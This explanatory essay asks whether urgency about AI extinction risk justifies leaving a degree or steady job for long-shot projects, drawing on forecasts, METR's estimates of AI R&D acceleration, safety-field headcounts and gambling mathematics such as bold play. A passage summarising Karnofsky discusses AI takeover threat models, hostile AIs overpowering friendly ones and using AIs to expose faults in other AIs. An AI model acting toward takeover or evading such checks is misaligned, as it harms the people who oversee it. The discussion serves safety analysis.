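# Career decisions under urgency about existential risk, and whether slow progress justifies high-variance projects

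## What is a high-variance career choice, and why might urgency call for one?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*. Some people who work on such risks, or want to, believe the work is advancing too slowly to succeed in time. Some of them see this as a reason to leave a dependable job or degree for a high-variance project, one whose possible results vary widely, usually with a high chance of failure and a small chance of very large success.

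Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and left without a degree. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, in an interview that Landymore recounts in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. Landymore describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Blair thought "a large majority of the scenarios" end in human extinction, given how companies are building it. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT. Blair says on her LessWrong profile that she writes the ML Safety Newsletter, and the profile lists issues of two safety newsletters up to April 2026.

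Much of the debate over choices like Blair's took place on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning and the risks of AI, and among effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good with their money and time. Many effective altruists take career advice from 80,000 Hours, an organisation named after the length of an average career (Qureshi, 2026). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (MIRI), Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 under another name, and its stated mission was to develop formal tools for designing safer AI. By its own account, MIRI shifted much of its focus in 2023 to telling a broad audience about the danger of extinction.

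Blair gave up some career capital, which 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* defines as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later. The guide lists skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", the time a person could comfortably live without an income. It also notes that people who finish college earn around 50% more than those who stop after high school, though income is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Blair lost a credential but could gain skills and connections in the field she wanted to join. Her choice was unusual but probably not very high-variance, because a salaried writer at an existing nonprofit produces fairly predictable work. Leaving MIT made Blair's own future more uncertain than it made her effect on the world.

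### Three judgements inside one feeling of urgency

People who feel urgency tend to merge three judgements: that the danger is large, that time is short, and that the present work is too slow. Blair's quoted words express only the first two. A person can hold any one of these judgements without the others, and each has its own critics.

Plenty of people reject the idea that the danger is large. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that extinction was far-fetched, though he accepted that AI does real harm. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed. That origin would be a reason to distrust companies' statements, but it cannot show that the belief is false. The security experts in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, argue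 for tighter oversight, not panic, in response to the incidents already on record. Someone could agree with them and take the danger seriously without seeing a need for desperate measures.

People who disagree about how much time is left have different timelines, meaning probability distributions over when AGI, or another decisive event, will arrive. Marcus called AGI within five years "extremely unlikely". Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had helped to run the university's AI safety club, thought it was perhaps four years away. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi that forecasters he trusted gave about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts concern different events, and Clark's leaves a 40%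 chance that the automation happens later or never. Some people act on much weaker grounds. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a student in Atlanta who had completed one year of university weighed leaving for AI safety, and admitted that the belief in short timelines behind the plan was "pretty unprincipled".

Short timelines can favour leaving college even without a risk of extinction. Jurković reasoned that AI might automate a graduate's career by the end of the decade, in which case each year of study uses up one of the few working years left.

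The third judgement concerns the work itself. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states it bluntly. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The post called the leading plan for it, which relies on repeated experiments with successive models, "underwhelmingly unambitious". Yet despite its severe criticism of the pace, the post considered this fairly conventional plan the closest thing to a plausible one, and more promising than most of the more speculative, purely theoretical work.

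The three judgements also support different choices. A large danger is a reason to enter the field, and a short time is a reason to choose work that produces results soon. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that a researcher who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. But quick work need not be risky. A newsletter produces results within weeks and seldom fails outright, while an ambitious theory may take ten years and still fail. Only the third judgement, that the present work is too slow, supports choosing a different kind of project, and only with some further assumptions.

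### Equal expected value, unequal variance

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* gives the example of two rescue efforts, one with a 10% chance of saving 100 people and the other with a 20% chance of saving 50. Both save 10 people on average. Variance measures how widely the results spread around the expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from that value, weighted by probability. For the effort that might save 100 people, the variance is 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 900.

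The table sets those two efforts between a steadier job and a longer shot. Every row has the same expected value.

| Job | Possible results | Expected lives saved | Variance | Chance of saving nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 9 or 11 lives, equally likely | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| Rescue effort with the better odds | 20% chance of 50 lives | 10 | 400 | 80% |
| Rescue effort with the worse odds | 10% chance of 100 lives | 10 | 900 | 90% |
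| Long shot | 1% chance of 1,000 lives | 10 | 9,900 | 99% |

A risk-neutral person, who chooses by expected value alone, has no preference among these jobs, even though the steady job always saves somebody and the long shot nearly always fails.

Much of the usual encouragement to take risks therefore rests on a different claim, that long shots often have higher expected value. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* compares a 10% chance of saving 200 lives, which saves 20 on average, with a 90% chance of saving 10, which saves 9. It gives several reasons why real careers may look like this. Helping twice as many people is twice as good, whereas doubling one person's wealth may add little to their life. In research and entrepreneurship, a few people account for much of the impact. An ambitious attempt teaches a person more about what they can do, and long shots attract less competition because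 governments and charities tend to avoid likely failures. An older Forum post, *Donating to high risk high reward charities*, similarly complained that even effective altruists tended to favour the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a life fairly reliably for around $3,000, over a riskier bet such as MIRI.

None of those reasons involves a deadline. The argument from urgency is different because it treats the spread itself as an advantage. Suppose success requires saving at least 500 lives. The steady job then has no chance of success and the long shot has a 1% chance, although their expected values in the table are the same. The case for variance depends heavily on whether work on existential risk has a threshold like this, which is a question of fact.

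### Risk to whom, and of what

A "risky" project may endanger the person doing it, have a high chance of achieving nothing, or have a chance of doing harm. A project can carry all three risks, and each calls for a different response.

The personal risks are to money, health and reputation. Caution about these is reasonable even for someone who is risk-neutral about doing good. As 80,000 Hours points out, most people would rather have $10 million for certain than a 20% chance of $100 million, although the gamble is worth twice as much on average. Caution can also be unselfish, since a person who is bankrupt or burnt out cannot try again. Bill Gates, often cited as a bold dropout, had arranged to be able to return to Harvard if Microsoft failed. The interviewees in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of conversations about risk and careers, disagreed mainly about who can afford to be bold.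 One thought a capable Harvard graduate who worried about making ends meet was being far too cautious. Another said that risky careers are frightening for working-class people with nothing to fall back on. Some personal risks also depend on whether a person's forecast about AI is right. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, does not save for retirement, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026), a decision that will cost him most if he is wrong about AI and lives to old age.

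People usually use "long shot" to mean work that may well achieve nothing. One 80,000 Hours interviewee described work that has a one in twenty chance of a huge impact and is otherwise a waste of effort, and expected people to neglect it because it is so unappealing. Another advised readers to "take a high variance approach" to their careers, and suspected that people who think they care only about impact avoid strange projects because these are lonely and hard to explain to friends. Even when a long shot achieves nothing, the person has given up other work they could have done. In the table, that work is the steady job, which would have saved about ten lives.

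A project has downside risk if it might leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. Convergence Analysis gives the examples of spreading dangerous information and diverting money or attention from more valuable work, and notes that career choices can have such effects too. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, one option has a 99% chance of saving 10 people and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200, so their expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives. A third has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. Its expected value is 36 − 18 = 18 lives, the highest of the three. But if the true chance of causing the deaths is 2%, the expected value falls to zero, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance in advance. 80,000 Hours encourages ambition but recommends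 avoiding projects that might do serious harm and aiming high among the rest.

People can fear the wrong risk. Someone who applies for a grant to start an odd project and is turned down has lost only a little time, whereas publishing a dangerous finding may harm others even if the person who publishes it loses nothing.

### The argument in steps

The argument that slow progress justifies the riskier path needs at least eight premises when someone facing the choice spells it out in the first person.

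1. The danger is large enough to make reducing it the purpose of my career. This is contestable, as Marcus and Ball show.
2. The decisive event will probably come within a few years. Informed people disagree about this too, and many hold their view with little confidence.
3. At the present pace, the people already working on the problem will not solve it in time. This is contestable and hard to measure.
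4. More work of the same kind, mine included, would therefore make almost no difference. Step 3 does not establish this. A field can be far behind and still gain from each extra pair of hands.
5. When ordinary work will probably fall short, a project with widely spread results has a better chance of success than one with narrowly spread results. This is true under certain mathematical conditions, and people can dispute whether those conditions hold.
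6. The unusual project open to me has a real chance of a very large success. This is contestable in every single case. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, when about 2% did.
7. If the project fails, it will leave the world no worse. This is contestable, and the person running the project may be badly placed to judge it.
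8. I can bear the failure myself. This depends on savings, health and dependants more than on any theory.
9. So I should take the riskier path.

The conclusion also requires a fair comparison with what the person would otherwise do. The student in Atlanta recognized that they would probably have given classes about a tenth of their full effort if they had stayed enrolled. Counting everything a diligent student gains from a degree would therefore have overstated the case for staying.

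Someone who is 90% sure of each of the eight premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 43% sure that all of them hold. In practice the premises are not independent, since someone who expects AGI very soon will also tend to think current work is too slow. One false premise also would not show that the riskier path is a mistake. The general case for ambition does not depend on steps 2 to 5, so someone who rejects every claim about deadlines might still choose the long shot because its expected value is higher.

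## Is progress too slow, and how could anyone tell?

Someone who calls the work on a risk too slow is comparing how much progress is still needed, how fast people are making it, and how much time is left. If a student has 40 pages of a thesis left to write, 15 days to do it, and a pace of two pages a day, the thesis will end up 10 pages short. The student can be sure of this because they know all three numbers.

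Whether progress on AI risk is too slow depends on how much is required, how fast it is happening, and how much time is left. People who work on AI risk know none of these well. The progress required is the least clear, because it depends on how hard alignment is. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks that aligning AI of roughly human ability might turn out to be trivial or "fiendishly hard". Anyone can count researchers and papers to get a partial view of the present rate, but nobody has a unit for measuring how much of the problem they have solved. The time left is a forecast, although researchers can measure how fast AI is improving, which is one of the things it depends on.

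### The pace of AI

The closest look at that speed so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

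The main measure was an index that combines scores on many standard tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

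These figures imply very different amounts of remaining time. Suppose a decisive event was six years away at the old pace, and the new pace holds steady.

| Analysis by METR | Speed relative to the old pace | Years left, instead of six |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Progress may accelerate further, because better models could speed up the making of still better ones. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI help this implies. She models capability as training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add up. If both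 used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and in her simple model the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers must therefore get four to nine times as much done.

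Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up. After allowing for this, Cotra estimates a gain of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported twelve. If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the calculation starts from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, and both factors again contribute equally at first, methods improve only 1.8 times as fast and researchers get about three times as much done, before allowing for discoveries running out.

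Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, though METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Public data point the same way but are less precise. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, but several different curves fitted each measure well, so it could not settle on a growth rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Some of the increase in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so the combined rate would rise even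 if neither company sped up.

Measurement is becoming harder as models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Nikola Jurković, the Harvard graduate who expected AGI in about four years, is a co-author.

Fast progress does not mean present models are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The time left also depends partly on what companies and governments decide. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes heads of leading AI companies calling for a slowdown that September. Acting on such calls would give safety researchers more time even if they worked no faster.

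### The pace of safety work

A 2025 count found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The total grew by about 40% a year, although some of the increase may come from more thorough counting. Readers objected that the count missed many academics and included people at broad institutes who spend only part of their time on AI safety. At least by headcount, the field grew faster than expected. A model fitted in 2022 had predicted 484 technical staff by 2025, and the new count found 620.

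The AI safety field remains small beside the industry it is trying to make safe. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that four leading AI companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that safety research was now limited mainly by a lack of people rather than money, as reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff and could not find enough people, even though it offered salaries of up to $503,000.

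Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field a year earlier. But most are beginners, and the field lacks experienced researchers to supervise them and people to run its organisations. Output will therefore probably grow more slowly than headcount for some years.

None of this settles whether safety work is too slow. A 40% rise in staff and a doubling in the speed of AI progress are in different units, and neither measures how much safety work is enough. Britain's AI safety institute has warned policymakers that the monitoring of models is advancing too slowly compared with the models themselves, according to a news summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. But relative speed doesn't determine whether monitoring catches what matters. Headcounts will also become a worse guide to output if AI does more of the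 safety research. Faster AI progress would then leave less time but may increase the amount of safety work done each month. How much depends on whether AI is as useful for alignment as for making models more capable, and on how much computing power companies give to each.

The gap is easier to measure for engineered pandemics than for AI. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 326 days later. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days for the next pandemic. Protective masks, air disinfection and the screening of DNA orders already exist, so much of the remaining work is to pay for them and put them in place. Nobody knows when an attack might come, but a health official can say what is missing and roughly what it would cost, which an alignment researcher usually cannot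 do. A measurable gap can still be large. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI.

### How bad is the position?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, put humanity's chance of surviving AI near zero in 2022 and advised people to work for small improvements in the odds. He was no less pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They put their hope in an international halt because they do not expect researchers to solve alignment in time.

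Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's 2022 view in "Success without dignity". He claimed that humanity would have a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He wrote that we are not "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". This S-shaped curve plots the probability of success against the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom and steepest in the middle, so work that doubles the odds raises a 1% chance to about 2%, but a 40% chance to 57%. The disagreement over the odds is therefore also about how much ordinary work can achieve.

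Karnofsky's argument begins with AI of roughly human ability. Alignment might be easy at that level, or fairly simple precautions might be enough. Developers could train some AIs to expose faults in others, attack their own models to find weaknesses, or use what they learn about a model's internal states. If this produced many safe AIs, they could do safety research. They might find a method of alignment that works for stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict controls. They might also fix enough security holes so that even very capable AIs could be contained.

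Karnofsky considered three objections: AI might outgrow its supervisors too quickly, even human-level systems might acquire dangerous aims, or a few hostile AIs might defeat many friendly ones. He gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. But if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 22%. That is still well above zero, and he had claimed little more than that. He also granted that with more thought he might become about 70% confident in Soares's much more pessimistic view.

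Some of the conditions he assumed have since worsened, and others have improved. He took comfort from the fact that the models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results, but he guessed that this would change. It has, and developers now train the "reasoning" models behind much of the recent acceleration largely in this way. The safety field, which he had assumed would not grow, has nearly tripled. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and told 80,000 Hours that year about dozens of good opportunities to make AI safer.

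Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, who leads the company's alignment science, gave a much-quoted estimate in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years is above 10%. He gave it after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that Hubinger considered present models low-risk and worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also agreed with Coxon and acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that the figure applies "without proper safeguards". That condition would make it an estimate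 for a world that neglects the problem rather than a forecast for the actual world.

Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, not based on any experiment. "Above 10%" is only a lower bound, so it does not contradict Yudkowsky. But someone who reads it as roughly 10% or 20% places humanity on the upper half of the success curve, where the lack of a finished plan is alarming but ordinary safety work still improves the odds. People who cite Hubinger as evidence that the situation is desperate are usually relying more on the missing plan than on the number.

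### Does a career keep the problem alive?

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, the essayist Alexey Guzey cites a remark by the writer Patrick MacKenzie that people assign a problem as a project if they want it solved and as a job if they don't. Guzey imagines a government department that every year reports progress, finds the problem more pressing than ever and asks for more staff. Someone whose income and reputation depend on a danger will find it hard to conclude that the danger has passed. If Guzey is right, progress is slow partly because of how the work is organised.

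He also counts as losses the cures, engineering and art that talented people might have produced instead, and suspects that warnings about AI helped speed up its development. His view is based partly on a belief he calls almost metaphysical, that paying attention to something brings more of it into the world. He offers no evidence for this belief, but the rest of his case does not depend on it.

MacKenzie's rule has clear exceptions. Salaried staff at the World Health Organization ran the campaign that ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio and paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. Its employees had every incentive that Guzey describes, but they still helped to solve the problem. As he would predict, the charity survived, turning to birth defects once the vaccine had removed most of its original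 purpose.

Guzey concedes that working on an asteroid due to strike in ten years would be "amazing", because people would deal with it and then move on. But the people who protect the Earth from asteroids do have careers in it. In 1998 the United States Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and astronomers reached that target around 2011, a few years late. Like the smallpox campaign, they had a defined target and could count how much of it remained. Having a defined endpoint seems to matter more than whether people are paid for the work. AI safety has no agreed endpoint, so Guzey's warning still has some force there.

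His point about incentives applies in other directions too. Employees of AI companies have reasons to believe the danger is manageable, and Coxon gave up a job to say it was not. Nobody's incentives change the size of the risk. An asteroid with a 10% chance of striking within ten years would presumably still deserve the work, so someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate has little reason to accept Guzey's conclusion.

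### A feeling of slowness as evidence

People judge pace badly, even in their own work. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks programmers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026, but it has only weak evidence of how much. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by wunan cited this trial as a reason to disbelieve Anthropic employees who reported that AI had doubled their output. The same doubt applies to the twelvefold gain in Cotra's comparison and to a safety researcher's sense of getting nowhere.

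Forecasts of AGI have a poor record. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. Warnings of catastrophe have also failed. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow considered it certain that if enough countries built nuclear weapons, some would go off within ten years. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions to starve in the 1970s. All four were able and well informed, and several used their short deadlines to argue for drastic action.

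That record is biased because nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, so every such forecast that people can check is false. Forecasts of AI progress do not have this problem. Simon expected too much, but recent forecasts have often underestimated progress, so his mistake is a poor reason to relax. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected a score of about 13%, and the best model reached 50%.

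The feeling that one's own field is slow is weaker evidence than any of these forecasts, because people in successful fields often have it too. Karnofsky suspects that most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from close up. Suppose that workers feel hopelessly slow in 90% of efforts that fail and 80% of those that succeed. Someone who thought failure was 50% likely should then raise that estimate only to about 53% on noticing the feeling. Missing a milestone that was written down in advance with a date would be much stronger evidence.

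## When does being behind make a riskier plan the better one?

If there is good evidence that a field is progressing too slowly to succeed by its deadline, the people in it may do better with a plan that has more variable results, even if that plan achieves less on average. *down by 30*, a LessWrong post, describes an American football team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left and needs four touchdowns. Short, safe passes would probably produce one touchdown, or two with luck. A long pass might fail 95% of the time, but only long passes gain ground fast enough, so the post recommends throwing them. It warns that the safe passes feel productive but lead to certain defeat. An author's comment under the post applies the lesson to AI alignment, on the view that the world might end in about ten years.

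The advice holds under conditions that mathematicians and biologists have worked out precisely. Some of those conditions are doubtful for existential risk.

### The threshold formula

A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, review a model of this problem that dates from 1981, and it fits a research field just as well. Let R be the progress that success requires and m the average progress to expect by the deadline. Let s be the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If progress follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

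P(success) = Φ((m − R)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) is 50%. Increasing s moves the fraction in the brackets closer to zero. This raises the chance of success if m is below R, because the fraction is then negative, and lowers it if m is above R. The table uses R = 100.

| Average progress (m) | Chance of success if s = 10 | Chance of success if s = 40 |
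|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 0% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 0.003% | 16% |
| 90 | 16% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 120 | 98% | 69% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99.4% |

Accepting the wider spread multiplies a field's chance of reaching the threshold about 5,000 times if it expects 60 units, but cuts that chance by more than a quarter if it expects 120. The choice matters much less when the field is far from the threshold in either direction, a point Lim and colleagues added to the older model. A wider spread alone can never give a field that is behind more than a 50% chance, so to do better it has to raise its average.

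A field that is behind can also improve its chance of success by accepting lower average progress in exchange for more spread. A bold plan with m = 50 and s = 40 has an 11% chance, compared with 0.003% for the steadier plan with the higher average. The bold plan would have the same chance as the steady one even if its average were −60. Negative progress means making the problem worse, so anyone who took the formula literally would accept projects that will probably do harm.

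The outcomes of real long shots seldom follow a bell curve, and when they don't, the plan with the widest spread is not always the best. The four jobs compared earlier all save ten lives on average. If success means saving at least 40 people, the steady job cannot succeed, and the best choice is the rescue effort, which has a 20% chance of saving 50. The long shot, with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, is a poor choice for that goal and becomes the best one only if success means saving more than 100 people. Someone who is behind needs a gamble just large enough to reach the goal, because at the same average, more spread than that lowers the chance of success.

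In ice hockey, a team that is losing near the end can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. According to Chance's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown estimated each team's chance of scoring at 0.65% in every ten seconds of normal play. With the goalkeeper off, the losing team's chance rises to 1.97% and its opponents' to 4.3%. On average, the move makes the score worse for the losing team, but it can still help a team that is one goal down with two minutes left. At these rates, that team's chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out rises from about 7% to 17%. Its opponents' chance rises from 7% to 37%, but this hardly matters because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

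Hockey coaches pull the goalie too late. A team that is one goal down should do it with about six minutes left, but teams usually wait until fewer than two remain, according to a notice from Brown's university on Newswise. Asness and Brown blame reputation, Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Avoid 'Sudden Death' Situations* reports, because "winning ugly is undervalued versus losing elegantly". A researcher's reputation may also suffer if an odd project fails, so people in a field that is behind may take fewer risks than the field needs.

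### Bold play

The formula treats the whole period before the deadline as a single gamble, but a career consists of many, and people can change course after each one. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed a similar problem, in which a gambler needs a certain sum, may bet any part of what they have, and either wins or loses the amount of the bet. They proved that if the odds are unfavourable, the gambler can do no better than "bold play", which means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

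*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* credits Ross with the result that, if the odds are favourable and there is a smallest permitted bet, the gambler should always make that bet. The table shows the chances of reaching the target for a gambler who starts with one eighth of it. Under bold play, this gambler must win three times in a row.

| Chance of winning each bet | Success with bold play | Success when staking one eighth of the target each time |
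|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 34.7% |

At a 40% chance, each bet loses a fifth of the stake on average, so a gambler who makes many small bets gradually loses money. At 60%, each bet gains a fifth of the stake on average, and making many small bets lets those gains accumulate. LibreTexts' *Optimal Strategies* proves that at these odds, if there is no minimum bet, the gambler can bring the chance of success as close to certainty as they want by making the bets small enough.

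The gambler in every row has seven eighths of the way to go, so distance from the goal is not enough to justify boldness. Ordinary safety work is like a favourable bet if it tends to close the gap between what people know and what they need to know, and like an unfavourable one if the gap tends to widen, for instance because AI becomes harder to control faster than researchers learn to control it. Knowing that a field has barely started doesn't tell us which of these is true.

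A deadline can make bold bets the better choice even when the odds are good. A gambler who has one eighth of the target, three bets left and a 60% chance of winning each bet has to stake everything each time, because smaller stakes can't reach the target in three bets. This succeeds 21.6% of the time, as the table shows. Staking an eighth of the target at a time takes at least seven bets, and with exactly seven it succeeds only 2.8% of the time.

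Most deadlines leave room for a plan between the safest and the riskiest. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) describes a gambler who must repay a loan shark by a fixed date. In one example, the gambler has $100, needs $200 and has a 60% chance of winning each bet. Staking everything takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time. Betting a dollar at a time almost always succeeds but takes 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of the money in hand takes about 45 rounds and succeeds 99.99% of the time. A gambler with a few hundred rounds left therefore has good reason to bet more than a dollar at a time, but no reason to stake everything.

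Ekhad and Zeilberger find the best stake by working backwards from the deadline. Let f(i, T) be the best possible chance of success with i dollars and T rounds left, and let p be the chance of winning a bet. Then

f(i, T) = the largest value, over all permitted stakes x, of p × f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p) × f(i − x, T − 1)

With no rounds left, a gambler's chance of success is 1 if they have reached the target and 0 otherwise. The gambler can work backward from those values to find the best stake with one round left, then with two, and so on. The best stake depends on how much money the gambler has and how many rounds remain, so a gambler who needs to be bold now may need to be cautious after a win. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a dependable job because the field is behind would have reason to reconsider if the field caught up.

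Even at unfavourable odds, a gambler can sometimes start with a smaller bet without lowering the chance of reaching the target, provided there is time for more rounds. LibreTexts describes infinitely many other strategies that do exactly as well as bold play. For example, a gambler with three eighths of the target and a 40% chance of winning each bet would stake all three eighths under bold play. Staking one eighth instead, in the hope of reaching half the target first, gives the same 25.6% chance of eventual success. A person considering a drastic change of career may similarly be able to try a small version of the project first without reducing the chance of a large success.

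That also helps because people rarely know their odds, a problem the original theorem left out. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the chance of winning each bet, so a gambler can use one without knowing whether the game is favourable. But these gamblers find out at once whether they have won, while a researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea works.

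Other changes to the game weaken the case for bold play. The requirement for AI safety may rise as AI improves, like a target that moves away from the gambler. That seems a reason to hurry, and *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos in the presence of inflation* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) recounts a proof that bold play remains optimal with a receding target when the odds are unfavourable and each win pays the amount staked, though not for some other payoffs. Dubins later showed that bold play can also fail to be optimal if the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler has. A field's chances probably do depend on its resources, since an ambitious project is more likely to work when experienced people are available to run it.

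### Gambling on the success curve

People who argue about AI usually give a probability of survival, not units of progress, so they use the logistic success curve in place of the threshold formula. A project that is equally likely to raise or lower humanity's log-odds of success by 2, using natural logarithms, will either multiply or divide the odds by about 7.4. This changes the average probability of success even though the average log-odds stay the same.

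| Chance of success before | If the gamble works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 15% | 57% | 2.3% | 29% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 35% | 66% |

The gamble raises a chance of success that starts below 50% and lowers one that starts above it, as extra spread does in the threshold formula. The gain is largest for someone who is behind but still in contention. The gamble adds more than 14 percentage points to a 15% chance but only 2.5 points to a 1% chance, although that more than triples it.

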